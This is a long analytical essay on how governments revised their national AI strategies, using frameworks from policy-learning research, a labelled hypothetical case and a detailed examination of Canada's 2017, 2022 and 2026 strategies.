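# What governments learned between their first and second national AI strategies

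## What national AI strategies are and which have been revised

A national AI strategy is a government document that is wholly about artificial intelligence (AI) and covers the whole country, whatever its title. It sets out what the government wants from the technology, what it will spend on it and how it plans to limit the harm. Canada published what is widely regarded as the first one in March 2017. By the end of 2025 about 95 countries had a strategy, and many of the early ones had already been revised, some more than once.

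A government may publish a second AI strategy after finding that the first did not work, after reading neighbouring countries' strategies, or after an election. Policy researchers define policy learning as a lasting change in policymakers' beliefs about a problem or a policy, caused by experience, analysis or exchange with others. A new strategy does not prove that such a change took place. To tell which revisions involved learning, one needs to know what national AI strategies are and which of them count as revisions.

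### What goes into a strategy, and who writes it

Canada's newest strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), is a fairly typical example. Its six "pillars" range from protecting people against AI's harms to building alliances abroad. Under these pillars, the government aims to have 60 percent of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12 percent now, and a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. One pillar is sovereign AI, meaning a state's ability to build or run AI using infrastructure, data and firms under its own control. The government's stated reason is that Canadian organisations depend on foreign providers for computing power. The principles are less specific. The government calls trust the strategy's "north star" and makes a "commitment to dynamism", which amounts to a promise to adapt as the world changes. Most of the institutions already existed, including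 three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

Few of the early strategies were this broad. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, surveyed the 18 that existed by November 2018 and sorted their contents into eight areas: scientific research, talent, skills and the future of work, industrial use, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Only five strategies touched all eight areas, and seven touched four or fewer. Research or industrial use came top in 15 of them, and inclusion came last overall. (Dutton wrote for CIFAR, the research institute that ran much of Canada's first strategy, so his survey is not a wholly disinterested source on Canada's place in the story.)

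Funding varied even more. Australia's strategy came with less than US$25 million and South Korea's with nearly US$2 billion. Nine of the 18 governments had attached funding to specific policies. The other nine had published what Dutton calls guiding documents, which list objectives for later policy and have no budget. China's 2017 plan was a guiding document, but within about a year the government had announced details and funding for a US$2 billion AI park.

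Ministries write much of the text, often with outside help. Before the United Kingdom's first AI package in 2018, the government asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jerome Pesenti, a former IBM vice president, to review the industry, and it adopted many of their 18 recommendations six months later. France's government based its 2018 strategy largely on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who sat in parliament. Canada's 2026 strategy followed advice from a 28-member task force and more than 11,000 public submissions. The minister says the strategy reflects this input, but the number of submissions doesn't show whether any of them changed the text.

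The main difference between a strategy and a law is that a strategy binds nobody outside the government. Canada's parliament never passed the comprehensive AI bill an earlier government had proposed. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie wrote in *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* that the 2026 strategy helps fill the resulting gap and that they expect it to shape future bills. In the strategy, the government calls for modern privacy and online safety laws, but only parliament can enact them.

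A strategy is also separate from the budget that funds it. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page, Budget 2017 provided C$125 million for Canada's first strategy, Budget 2021 provided C$443.8 million for its successor, and a 2024 fiscal statement added C$174 million. Headline figures in the strategies therefore need careful reading. The 2026 strategy contains more than C$2 billion of spending, but Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) pointed out that the government had already announced some of the measures. The Canadian Press, in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), called the strategy "light on timelines and details".

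### How many countries have one

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states one by one and found that 49 countries had a national AI strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. They define a strategy as a document that is strictly about AI and covers a whole country, so they include action plans, strategic programmes and policy frameworks, whatever the title. They exclude digital strategies that have a chapter on AI, and plans for a single sector or a single part of government, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence ministry.

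Other researchers get different totals. In *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), Roxana Radu, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, combined her own data with two public databases and found more than 80 countries with an official strategy by mid-2025. *How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, the founders of the policy-mapping platform x.Machina, covers 56. *The quest for national AI success across the globe* covers only 34.

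The counts differ partly because they were made at different dates and partly because the teams found different documents and differed on what counted as a strategy. Antoine and Chalmers include New Zealand, Malawi and Moldova, while Faveri and Bhasin list New Zealand as still drafting and the other two as having neither a strategy nor a draft in progress. Their own appendix names 93 countries, not 95, and they could not obtain the documents for ten of those, including Croatia and Ghana. The total is best given as "about 95", and a difference of five or ten countries between two counts means very little.

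The exact number of national AI strategies is uncertain, but rich and large countries clearly went first. *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), the second edition of Dutton's survey, reports that by January 2020 all 15 of the world's largest economies had a strategy or were preparing one. Since then, new adopters have increasingly been other countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024 were in emerging economies. Richer countries have kept publishing at a slower pace, and much of what they publish consolidates earlier work. Malta's government, for example, updated its strategy to fit the European Union's AI Act. The Stanford report warns that all such counts cover what governments have published, so they measure intent, not progress.

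### What counts as a second generation

Counting revisions is harder than counting strategies. A country's first generation is its original strategy, and its second is the next document that its government presents as updating, renewing or replacing the original. Later generations follow the same rule. Going by the government's own presentation avoids having to decide how much must change before a document counts as new.

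Radu instead ties the term to a period. *The second generation of national AI strategies* (Radu, 2024) names eight countries whose governments updated their strategies between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In a later book chapter, *AI governance pathways*, Radu (2026) extended the period to 2023 and compared four early revisers, whose approaches to international governance she found increasingly alike. Most of Radu's second generation was written before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI to a mass public. Little mention of chatbots in those documents would therefore reflect when they were written, not how well governments learn.

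The two ways of counting also disagree about particular countries. Radu treats the British and Australian documents of these years as revisions, and Dutton had counted both countries among his 18 in 2018. But Britain's 2018 document was a "sector deal", an agreement between the government and one industry, and Australia had only a small funding package. When the British government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021, *UK's AI masterplan vs reality*, an article from the engineers' body the IET, described the country as joining the nations with such ambitions, not as updating an earlier plan. If plans for a single industry do not count, Britain's first strategy dates from 2021 and its second from 2025. Japan is a closer call, because it already had a guiding document on AI by 2018, but the series that its government has since updated by name begins in 2019.

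Sources count national strategies differently. Dutton counted Singapore among countries with a strategy in 2018 and Radu lists an update by 2022, but Singapore's government, in the OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025) entry, calls its 2023 strategy the second, after a first in 2019. Finland may have more versions than Radu's list shows. According to NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, Finland's economy ministry published a strategy in October 2017 and updated it in 2019, before Radu's period begins. If the Finnish document on her list is a further update, Finland had reached a third version when most governments had not published a first.

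The 2026 document is Canada's third strategy, because a renewal is enough to count under the rule above and the 2021 budget set money aside to "renew" the 2017 strategy, as the Canadian technology council ICTC noted at the time. One could argue that it is only the second, since the government describes the 2017 strategy and its successor as Phase I and Phase II of a single Pan-Canadian strategy. The date of the second strategy is also open to argument. The money came in the 2021 budget, but the minister launched the phase in June 2022, according to a handout from the Government of Canada (2024). The launch is the better date because that is when the government presented the new phase to the public.

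The United States arguably started before Canada. In 2016 the Obama administration published a National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which policy specialists usually regard as the first statement of American AI strategy, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Two years later, Dutton found no overarching American strategy and grouped the country with Russia. Both descriptions are defensible, because the 2016 plan covered federal research, while Dutton was looking for a coordinated policy for the economy and society. One reason to count 2016 as the start is that two later administrations explicitly updated that plan, in 2019 and 2023. By a stricter test, the American series could begin with the Action Plan of 2025.

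The European Union is not a country, and Faveri and Bhasin keep its plans separate from national ones, but its plans and laws influence the strategies its member governments write.

| Government | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2017, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | 2022, second phase | 2026, AI for All | |
| Singapore | 2019, National AI Strategy | 2023, National AI Strategy 2.0 | | |
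| United Kingdom | 2021, National AI Strategy | 2025, AI Opportunities Action Plan | | |
| United States | 2016, AI R&D Strategic Plan | 2019, update | 2023, update | 2025, America's AI Action Plan |
| France | 2018, AI for Humanity | 2021, second phase | 2025, third phase | |
| European Union | 2018, Coordinated Plan on AI | 2021, revised Coordinated Plan | 2025, AI Continent Action Plan | |
| Australia | 2021, AI Action Plan | 2025, National AI Plan | | |
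| Japan | 2019, AI Strategy 2019 | 2021, AI Strategy 2021 | 2022, AI Strategy 2022 | 2025, AI Basic Plan |
| Estonia | plan for 2019–2021 | plan for 2022–2023 | plan for 2024–2026 | |
| Egypt | 2021, National AI Strategy | 2025, second edition | | |
| China | 2017, New Generation AI Development Plan | 2025, "AI Plus" initiative | | |

China fits least well. Its 2017 plan has targets that run to 2030, and the 2025 initiative adds to the plan more than it replaces it. (The Chinese government also announced an action plan for global AI governance in July 2025, but that was a proposal to other states.)

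Whether a strategy is a government's first or second is a poor guide to what that government could have known when writing it. Six of the eleven second-generation documents, those of Canada, the United States, France, the European Union, Japan and Estonia, came before ChatGPT and the other five came after, so comparing them as a group would mix the two periods. The table includes at least one document from each of the eleven governments written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and at least one written after it, which allows a comparison across the largest change in public awareness of AI so far.

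The definition also leaves out a good deal of policy. It excludes broader digital strategies that include AI, such as the one Brazil had before its AI strategy, and plans for one ingredient of AI, such as Canada's strategy for sovereign computing power. It also excludes changes that a government makes without publishing a new strategy, such as moving money, setting up an agency or issuing an order. The C$174 million that Canada added in 2024 therefore does not count as a new generation. Nor does the executive order of January 2025 in which the American president rescinded earlier AI directives, although it changed policy six months before the Action Plan appeared. A government that learns steadily, correcting its programmes each year, could appear to have learned nothing if judged only by its strategies.

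The "presents as" wording also creates a bias in the other direction, because it lets people with an interest in the outcome decide what counts as a new strategy. A new minister gains more from launching a strategy than from continuing one, so the count of generations probably overstates how often the underlying policy has changed.

### How the choice of document changes the result

The same country can look quite different depending on which of its documents a researcher picks. Antoine and Chalmers, for example, used the most recent strategy from each of 56 countries and scored its text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored meaning rather than keywords, so two governments can have similar scores even if they use different vocabulary. They built two measures from these scores. One is the balance between language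 about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. The other is how much of the text is about delivery, which covers growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. They then clustered the countries into four groups using all eight scores.

The groups differ from the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. China is grouped with India, Japan and Estonia, while France and Germany are in a different group from Italy and Sweden. The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Australia, Britain, Bangladesh and Brazil.

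That placement of the United States is based on the Action Plan of July 2025, a broad document on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations for Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The recommendations include giving small businesses grants and tax incentives for AI, and making sure that security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models. Antoine and Chalmers write that this newer and thinner text would put the country elsewhere on the map, but they don't score it, so how far the United States would move is unknown.

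Taking the latest document from every government is a sensible rule, but here it could have made a change in the type of document look like a change in American priorities. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the Action Plan was high-level strategy, while the March text directly followed up an executive order of December 2025 that had called for legislative recommendations. The White House did not offer the March text as a replacement for the Action Plan, so it is not a fifth generation of American strategy. This problem is less serious for Antoine and Chalmers, who say they set out to map a moving field, than for anyone who wants to infer learning from the difference between two texts. Such a difference can be evidence that a government changed its mind only if both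 documents serve the same purpose.

Even where the documents do match, a change between them could have any of three explanations. The first is that governments learned, meaning that officials revised their beliefs after seeing what their earlier programmes had achieved or what AI had become. The second is that they copied what other governments, especially the leading ones, had just put into their strategies. The third is that political priorities changed, often with a new government, and officials rewrote the strategy to suit them.

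## How to tell learning from copying and from politics

A promise in a new strategy to double the budget for AI research could result from learning, copying or a change of political priorities. Political scientists have had the same trouble telling these causes apart in fields such as pensions, pollution and monetary policy, and they still don't agree on what counts as learning. In *The lessons of learning*, Bennett and Howlett (1992) compared five theories of learning and found that it is hard to turn into something a researcher can observe.

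### Rose: would the programme work here?

In *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), the political scientist Richard Rose asked when a programme that works in one place can be transferred to another. He defined a lesson as a causal explanation of why a programme succeeded or failed, together with a judgement on whether it would do the same at home.

Officials in a city with heavy traffic might admire London's congestion charge. A lesson from London would explain how the charge reduced traffic, not just report that traffic fell. Drivers pay a daily fee, cameras read their number plates so that few can dodge it, and some people who would have driven take the bus or the underground instead. The officials can check whether each step would work in their own city. If it has few buses, drivers have nothing to switch to, and the same charge might anger commuters and barely reduce traffic. Rose calls this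 check prospective evaluation, because officials judge the programme before anyone at home has tried it.

Rose thought that officials rarely search for new ideas until they are dissatisfied with what they have. They can then look back at their own country's earlier programmes or across to other places. Where they look depends on which places feel close to them, which experts know one another, how much governments depend on each other and how much authority international bodies have. They may not find the best programme available. A government that borrows mainly from its neighbours may still be learning, though from a narrow range of examples.

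Rose ranks five ways officials can follow a programme they have found by how far each departs from the original. A city can copy London's scheme nearly intact. It can adapt the scheme, for example by charging less because local wages are lower. It can build a hybrid from two places, such as London's cameras and Singapore's practice of varying the price by road and time of day. It can create a synthesis, combining familiar parts from several places into something new. Or it can take only inspiration and design a scheme that exists nowhere else.

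The ranking does not measure how much anyone learned. A city can learn from London by copying its charge after checking it against local traffic, and it can invent its own scheme without learning from anybody. In the dispute over AI strategies, copying should therefore have a narrower meaning than it does on Rose's list, namely adopting another government's policy without working out whether it would succeed at home.

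### May: what does a government learn?

Rose is mostly concerned with programmes, but governments can also learn about other things. May's *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992) distinguished instrumental, social and political learning. Instrumental learning is about which tools work. *Learning in Political Analysis*, Vagionaki and Trein's review of the field, describes it as evaluating tools and redesigning them after experience with implementation, experiments or pilot projects. Social learning is about what the problem or goal is, and political learning is about how to win support.

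The three kinds of learning should change different things. After instrumental learning, a government keeps its goal but changes its tools, such as its grants, penalties or agencies. After social learning, it redefines the goal or the group of people it means to help. After political learning, it changes its arguments or their audience, while the policy itself may stay the same.

*Policy Failure and Policy Learning* applies these ideas to three American towns that tornadoes struck between 2007 and 2013. It found that the kind of learning varied with the kind of failure. Instrumental learning followed where the danger had never reached the political agenda. The kinds of learning were different where officials had considered the danger but decided too late or never decided. Learning also depended on whether a town had dealt with the problem before and on its capacity to learn.

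One of the towns, Moore, Oklahoma, adopted a stricter building code in 2014, the year after its tornado. By May's definitions that is a change of tool, since the aim was still to keep people alive indoors. Greensburg, Kansas, is harder to classify. After its 2007 tornado, the town decided to rebuild as a model of green construction, which looks like social learning because the town redefined the purpose of rebuilding. But a tornado is not evidence about energy use. The storm may have given people who already wanted a greener town a chance to build one, in which case nobody's beliefs needed to change.

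*Fostering Policy Learning* (May 1999) distinguishes social learning, about "what is desired", from instrumental learning, about "what works". The same distinction is useful for AI strategies. A party that has discovered which promises win votes has learned something, but its beliefs about AI may not have changed, so political learning of this kind is better counted as politics.

### Hall: how much has changed?

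In the 1970s and 1980s, many political scientists explained policy by asking who had the power to get their way. Hugh Heclo, who studied social policy in Britain and Sweden, agreed that power mattered but thought that governments also puzzle, spending much of their time trying to work out what to do. Peter Hall found the idea promising but sketchy. In *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state*, a working paper that preceded his better-known 1993 article, Hall (1990) described policy learning as governments deliberately changing their aims or methods because of how earlier policy turned out or what they have found out since.

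Hall then split policy into goals, tools and the settings of those tools. If the goal is to relieve poverty among old people, the tool might be a state pension and the setting its weekly amount. In first-order learning, a government changes only the setting. In second-order learning it changes the tool as well, and in third-order learning it changes the goals too.

He found examples of all three in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. First-order learning took place in most annual budgets, when the Treasury adjusted taxes and spending using the previous year's results and new forecasts. Second-order learning was rarer and included a new system of monetary control in 1971, cash limits on public spending in 1976 and a retreat from strict targets for monetary growth in 1981–83. In each case dissatisfaction with the old technique led to a new one while the aims stayed much the same.

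The third-order change was the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy. Keynesian governments had used taxes and spending to keep employment high, while monetarists put control of inflation first and relied on controlling the money supply. Hall compares such a shift to a scientific revolution. Officials normally work within what he calls a policy paradigm, a set of ideas about what the problem is, what policy can achieve and which tools are suitable. They take most of it for granted. When events don't fit the paradigm, officials first stretch it to cover them, then experiment. If the experiments fail, the paradigm and the people who defend it lose authority.

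In Hall's account, supporters of rival paradigms disagree about how the economy works, so they often can't agree on which data would settle the argument. Experts take different sides and politicians have to decide which experts to believe, so the result depends partly on who holds which office. Britain's shift owed a lot to past failures and also to the election of Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in 1979. An election just before a large policy change is therefore weak evidence against learning, because in Hall's account a large change usually needs both.

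His orders of change don't measure the quality of learning either. A ministry that raises a grant by 10 percent after a careful trial has made a first-order change on good evidence, while another may overturn all its goals after reading one newspaper article. Hall also counted learning only where it changed policy. But if learning is a change of belief, officials can learn that their programme works and leave it alone, and their next strategy won't show that they learned anything.

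### Dunlop and Radaelli: who teaches whom?

By the 2010s, research on policy learning had produced more theories than findings. Claire Dunlop and Claudio Radaelli found 833 political science articles on learning and narrowed them to 86, which still described learning along eleven different dimensions. In *Systematizing Policy Learning*, they reduced the eleven to four modes by asking how tractable the problem is and whether some actor has certification. A problem is tractable if people know a way to solve it, even a slow or expensive one. An actor has certification if society accepts it as competent, independent or both, so that others will treat it as a teacher.

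If a problem is hard and recognised experts exist, learning is epistemic, meaning that experts teach and policymakers listen. The standard example, which Dunlop and Radaelli take from the political scientist Peter Haas in *The lessons of policy learning*, is the clean-up of the Mediterranean. United Nations decision-makers came to believe they could save the sea because a group of scientists had knowledge nobody else had and a credible plan. Epistemic learning can go wrong if the experts don't understand politics, because policymakers then often reject their advice, as happened with scientific advice on growth hormones in the European Union. It can also go wrong if policymakers listen to experts who are mistaken.

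If the problem is hard and nobody has special authority, learning is reflexive. People with different kinds of knowledge discuss the problem and reconsider what they want, for example in a citizens' jury, where members of the public hear evidence and reach a view. Reflexive learning can change beliefs more deeply than the other modes, because participants may revise their idea of what is acceptable. But it needs open discussion, and governments more often hold consultations, which collect opinions on a plan officials have already drafted.

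Bargaining is the usual mode when a problem is tractable and many actors have a say. When a ministry and the trade unions negotiate over pensions, they trade and learn what the other side will accept, rather than seek the truth about pensions. Regular negotiators mostly confirm what they expected, while a newcomer can change how everyone sees the issue. Dunlop and Radaelli warn against bargaining over a problem that nobody understands, which they compare to trading with Monopoly money.

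The last mode is hierarchical learning, which happens when the problem is tractable and one body, such as a court, a regulator or an international lender, has the authority to set the rules. A ministry that rewrites its tendering procedure after losing in court has learned how to comply, but it may have learned only that, and its purchases may be no better.

One policy field can involve all four modes. A national AI strategy, for example, usually covers both tractable problems, such as how many doctoral places in AI to fund, and intractable ones, such as how to limit the risks of the most advanced models.

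None of the modes guarantees an improvement. Dunlop and Radaelli define learning as updating beliefs, and people can update towards a false belief or learn how to humiliate the opposition. Dunlop's 2019 piece for Cambridge's Bennett School describes how even real lessons can lead to bad policy. Governments may never apply them, as with many public inquiries, or may act on the experts' lessons without balancing them against what other groups have learned. Sometimes the lessons are irrelevant because the wrong people were involved from the start.

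### Why critics doubt the frameworks

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubted that lesson-drawing is a distinct way of making policy. They argued that officials who define a problem, look at options, ask what causes what and estimate the results are doing what textbooks call rational policymaking. Rose's account of lesson-drawing adds that some of the options come from elsewhere. Lodge and James seem right, but their objection matters little for a test of AI strategies. The test needs to separate governments that analysed their options from those that did not, whatever that analysis is called.

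Lodge and James were writing about policy transfer, a broader framework by David Dolowitz and David Marsh that covers voluntary borrowing and borrowing under pressure. Their more serious complaint was that Dolowitz and Marsh explain a failed transfer by relabelling it as a different type of transfer, which gives no independent reason for the failure. It would be just as circular to conclude from the success of a new AI strategy that its government had learned. The evidence that a government learned has to come from what it knew and did before the results came in.

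Vagionaki and Trein found a similar gap in the research on individual policies, which has no established standard for telling learning from mimicking. In studies of how policies spread, some researchers measure learning by results, such as how health spending changed after other governments adopted hospital reforms. Others use the share of a state's population that a policy already covers, as in work on smoking bans in American cities. This second measure shows how popular a policy is, and a government could respond to it in the same way whether it was following the crowd or studying the evidence. Vagionaki and Trein suggest looking for a real intention to learn. That would be a good standard if officials' intentions were on record.

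Official claims to have learned are also suspect. Thomas Birkland, who studies policy after disasters, calls many "lessons learned" reports fantasy documents. He argues that officials draft them in a hurry and for political rather than administrative purposes, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page. According to a brief from the same network, groups can also use a disaster to push aims they already had, especially when the response comes before anyone could have understood what happened.

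Official reviews can lead to learning, despite Birkland's scepticism. In *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, Stark (2019) interviewed 100 people about inquiries in four international cases and found that the inquiries regularly produced instrumental learning and substantial reforms, contrary to the conventional view among political scientists that inquiries teach governments nothing. A published review alone therefore doesn't show whether a government learned or was putting on a political show. Much depends on whether the review's findings match what the government then did.

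*Why policy failure is a prerequisite for innovation in the public sector* (Policy & Politics, 2024) summarises research suggesting that large policy changes are unlikely until an existing policy has visibly failed. But Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, point out that success and failure are labels people apply to a policy, often without any formal evaluation, rather than properties of the policy itself. A new minister who calls the previous strategy a failure is therefore giving an opinion, which may be politically convenient.

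The last objection dates from 1889, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in some 350 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently, since a custom that several peoples borrowed from one source should count only once. Researchers still call this Galton's problem. If governments read each other's documents, 30 similar strategies are not 30 separate discoveries. The similarity is not evidence of copying either if all 30 governments were responding to the same event.

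An event of this kind is a common shock. When oil prices jumped in late 1973, the United States, Britain and West Germany all restricted speeds on main roads within a few months. They didn't need to copy each other, because every government knew that cars burn less fuel at lower speeds. The release of ChatGPT could likewise have led governments to make similar changes to their AI policies independently.

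Timing and arbitrary details help to distinguish copying from separate responses to a common shock. A shock should change strategies at about the same time, while copying should spread changes from a leader to followers. Every government could work out for itself that it needed more computing power, but if two strategies reserve the same unusual percentage of it for start-ups, one government probably copied the other.

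### A test based on published traces

Each explanation should leave traces in the documents a government publishes and in the dates around them.

| Explanation | Traces to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The government names a shortcoming, has evidence of it from before the decision, and makes a matching change of tool or target | Officials gathered the evidence after the decision, or the change has nothing to do with the shortcoming |
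| Copying | The government names a model, or readers can see one in the text; the model came earlier; nobody assessed whether it would work at home | Officials adjusted the model to local conditions, or a common shock explains the similarity |
| Politics | The revision follows an election or a new minister's arrival, and the government drops earlier programmes without assessing them | The programmes survived the change of government, or an evaluation from before the election recommended ending them |

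To count as learning, a change must show all the traces in the row. A named shortcoming alone could be a slogan of the kind Bovens and 't Hart describe, and evidence alone could have gone unread. Matching the remedy to the problem rules out fantasy documents, in which the recommendation existed before the event that supposedly taught it. The evidence can come from abroad, as Rose's lessons often do, as long as officials considered whether it applied to their own country.

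A new strategy that follows a change of government is weak evidence of politics by itself, because some new governments use the strategy to act on an evaluation their predecessors commissioned and ignored. The row for politics therefore also requires that the government dropped programmes without assessing them. A government that ended a programme because a review found it useless has learned, even if it also blamed the previous minister.

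The test has a bias that is hard to remove, because it can only detect learning that somebody published. Officials may know from experience that a grant scheme is badly designed and quietly fix it, and ministers have good reasons not to advertise their own mistakes. A government that wants to look thoughtful can also easily add a paragraph on "lessons learned" without having learned anything. Requiring earlier evidence protects against such false claims but makes the test miss more real learning, so a finding of "no published sign of learning" is weaker than a finding of learning.

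### An invented revision

A hypothetical mid-sized European country published its first national AI strategy in 2020. An opposition party won the November 2024 election, a new minister took office in January 2025, and the second strategy came out that June. The individual measures suggest a mix of reasons for the new strategy, although the dates alone would suggest a political one.

The 2020 strategy set aside €50 million in vouchers that small firms could spend on AI advice. In 2023 the national auditor reported that firms had claimed only €15 million, four-fifths of which went to firms that already employed a data specialist. Firms without one didn't know what to ask for. The new strategy cites this report, ends the vouchers and pays for 60 advisers to visit firms without data specialists. This passes the test for learning because the government has named a shortcoming, the evidence predates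 the election and the remedy addresses the shortcoming. In May's terms it is instrumental learning, and in Hall's it is second-order, because the tool changed while the goal of getting small firms to use AI did not.

The new strategy also contains €400 million for a supercomputing centre. A larger neighbour had announced such a centre in September 2024, for three groups of users and with 20 percent of capacity reserved for start-ups. Without estimating demand, the new strategy names the same three groups and reserves the same 20 percent, although the neighbour has five times as many start-ups. A common shock could explain why both countries want more computing power, but it can't explain why they reserve the same share for start-ups, so the details of the centre look copied.

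In February 2025, one month after taking office, the minister closed an AI ethics council that the previous government had set up. The winning party had attacked the council in its campaign, and nobody reviewed its work before the closure. Politics explains this closure better than learning or copying does. The minister might still have been right about the council, because the test concerns only how the government reached its decision.

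The three measures have three different explanations, so a verdict on the whole strategy depends on how one weights them. Counting each measure equally gives a tie, but weighting them by cost makes copying the main explanation by far, because the supercomputer costs much more than the advisers. Reporting the measures separately and saying which ones matter most is more informative than a single verdict.

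The fourth measure is harder to classify. The new strategy sets up an AI safety institute on the advice of an expert panel. In March 2025 the panel reported that no ministry could test an advanced AI model, citing officials who had bought a chatbot for the tax office and had to rely on the seller's own safety tests. So the government identified a shortcoming, had evidence for it and chose a tool that matches it. But the neighbour had opened its own institute five months before the panel reported. The panel's members visited it, and they recommended the same name, the same staff of 80 and nearly the same duties. They spent one paragraph of their report on whether the country could hire 80 specialists, and wrote that it "should be feasible".

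Learning and copying explain this case equally well. The case for learning is that the neighbour's institute helped the panel understand a real local problem, the tax office chatbot. Rose would probably call the result a lesson, if a hastily checked one. The case for copying is that the panel looked for a problem after it had seen a solution it liked, and wrote one hopeful sentence about hiring instead of assessing whether the institute would fit. The published documents can't show which is right, because both explanations predict the same report, visit and institute.

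Other records, like minutes, might show whether the panel knew about the chatbot before its visit and whether it considered a cheaper option, such as paying the neighbour's institute to run the tests. Interviews with the panel's members could help, although people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. The government's later decisions also matter. If only 30 specialists apply and it redesigns the institute around them, somebody has learned by then, whatever happened in 2025. Until such records turn up, the institute should be counted as undecided, because counting it for either side would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

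## The view that governments learned from experience: Canada and Singapore

On the learning view, a government funds one thing, finds out what the money did not achieve, and pays for the missing part in its next AI strategy. Canada and Singapore fit this account better than most countries. Both governments have revised their strategies twice and published reasons for the changes, so the test for learning can be applied to each change. The test requires a named shortcoming, evidence from before the decision, and a remedy that matches the shortcoming.

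### Canada: from research to adoption

Canada's 2017 strategy mostly supported researchers. Its C$125 million paid for research chairs and for establishing the three national institutes, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. CIFAR ran the programme, which offered little to companies that might want to use AI.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, examined the results of the 2017 strategy in 2022 as part of a wider evaluation of its funding to CIFAR. According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), that review found that the strategy had largely achieved its aims. It had improved national coordination through the institutes, attracted and kept AI researchers, supported the training of new ones and spread responsible practices.

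By then the government had already funded a second phase in the April 2021 budget. It set aside C$185 million of the money for commercialisation, which meant helping companies to develop, sell and use AI. The institutes and five industry clusters were to spend that part. CIFAR received C$208 million for chairs and research, and smaller sums went to computing power and technical standards. ISED says the commercialisation money is meant to turn Canada's research strengths into real applications. The evaluation can't have prompted this apparent correction of the first strategy, because the evaluation came a year later and was favourable. Officials may well have seen the problem for themselves, but without a published record of that, Canada's first revision does not pass the test.

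ISED's evaluation of the second phase, which covers November 2020 to March 2025, is much better evidence. Several of its 12 findings were unwelcome. Only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, which put Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a 2021 Statistics Canada survey, 69 percent of respondents had trouble identifying a business case for AI. The institutes had 907 engagements with partners in 2024–25, twice their target, but still could not meet the demand from small firms.

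Canada had also lost ground in research, where it had spent the most. By the Paulson Institute's count, its share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10 percent in 2019 to 3 percent in 2022. Canada was still adding researchers, but other countries were adding them faster.

A C$40 million project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which managed it, had planned to spend C$618,628 in 2022–23 and spent nothing. Buying equipment took longer than planned because many organisations had a say and few machines were available. The partners then had to agree on how to share the equipment.

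AI for All, the new strategy the Government of Canada published on 4 June 2026, gives nearly the same diagnosis as the evaluators. About 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the figure was about 8 percent, compared with 26 percent in Germany and 18 percent in France. Of the firms that don't use AI, 78 percent don't see how it would help with what they sell. The government calls this a "translation problem".

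In May's terms this is social learning, because the government has changed its mind about what the problem is. In 2017 it thought Canada had too few AI researchers, whereas in 2026 it thinks most firms don't know what to do with AI. Its main measures are C$500 million for regional agencies that help firms adopt AI, a C$500 million lending programme, free basic training for everyone and an online tool that firms can use to judge whether they are ready for AI. Most of these address the new problem, but the loans do so less well, since a firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to borrow for it.

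The government doesn't explain how it chose its target of 60 percent adoption by 2034. Statistics Canada found that 14.5 percent of firms planned to be using AI by mid-2026, up from 12 percent the year before. At 2.5 points a year, adoption would reach about 35 percent in 2034. The evaluators' 4.7 percent and the strategy's 12 percent come from different dates and perhaps use different definitions, so whether Canada meets the target could depend partly on how adoption is measured.

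Trust is the other new theme. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada came 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems. The government concludes that low literacy and low trust are the main barriers to adoption. Its response includes training, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and C$50 million more for the AI safety institute.

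The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, reached a similar diagnosis in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*. It wrote that leadership in research had not produced broad innovation or productivity gains, and that few firms other than large ones used AI. The political timing also supports the view that Canada learned from experience. Mark Carney became prime minister in 2025 and appointed a minister for AI, but his government kept the institutes and plans to raise the number of CIFAR chairs from 130 to nearly 200. This expansion suggests that the government was not trying to erase its predecessor's work.

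Still, the connection between the evaluation and the strategy is an inference. AI for All mentions neither the 2017 strategy nor the evaluation, and it names a shortcoming of the Canadian economy, not of the government's own programmes. The evaluation is dated January 2025 but probably came out later, since it covers events up to the end of March and ISED lists it under 2025–26. Even so, the same ministry produced both documents, so officials almost certainly knew the findings while they were drafting the strategy.

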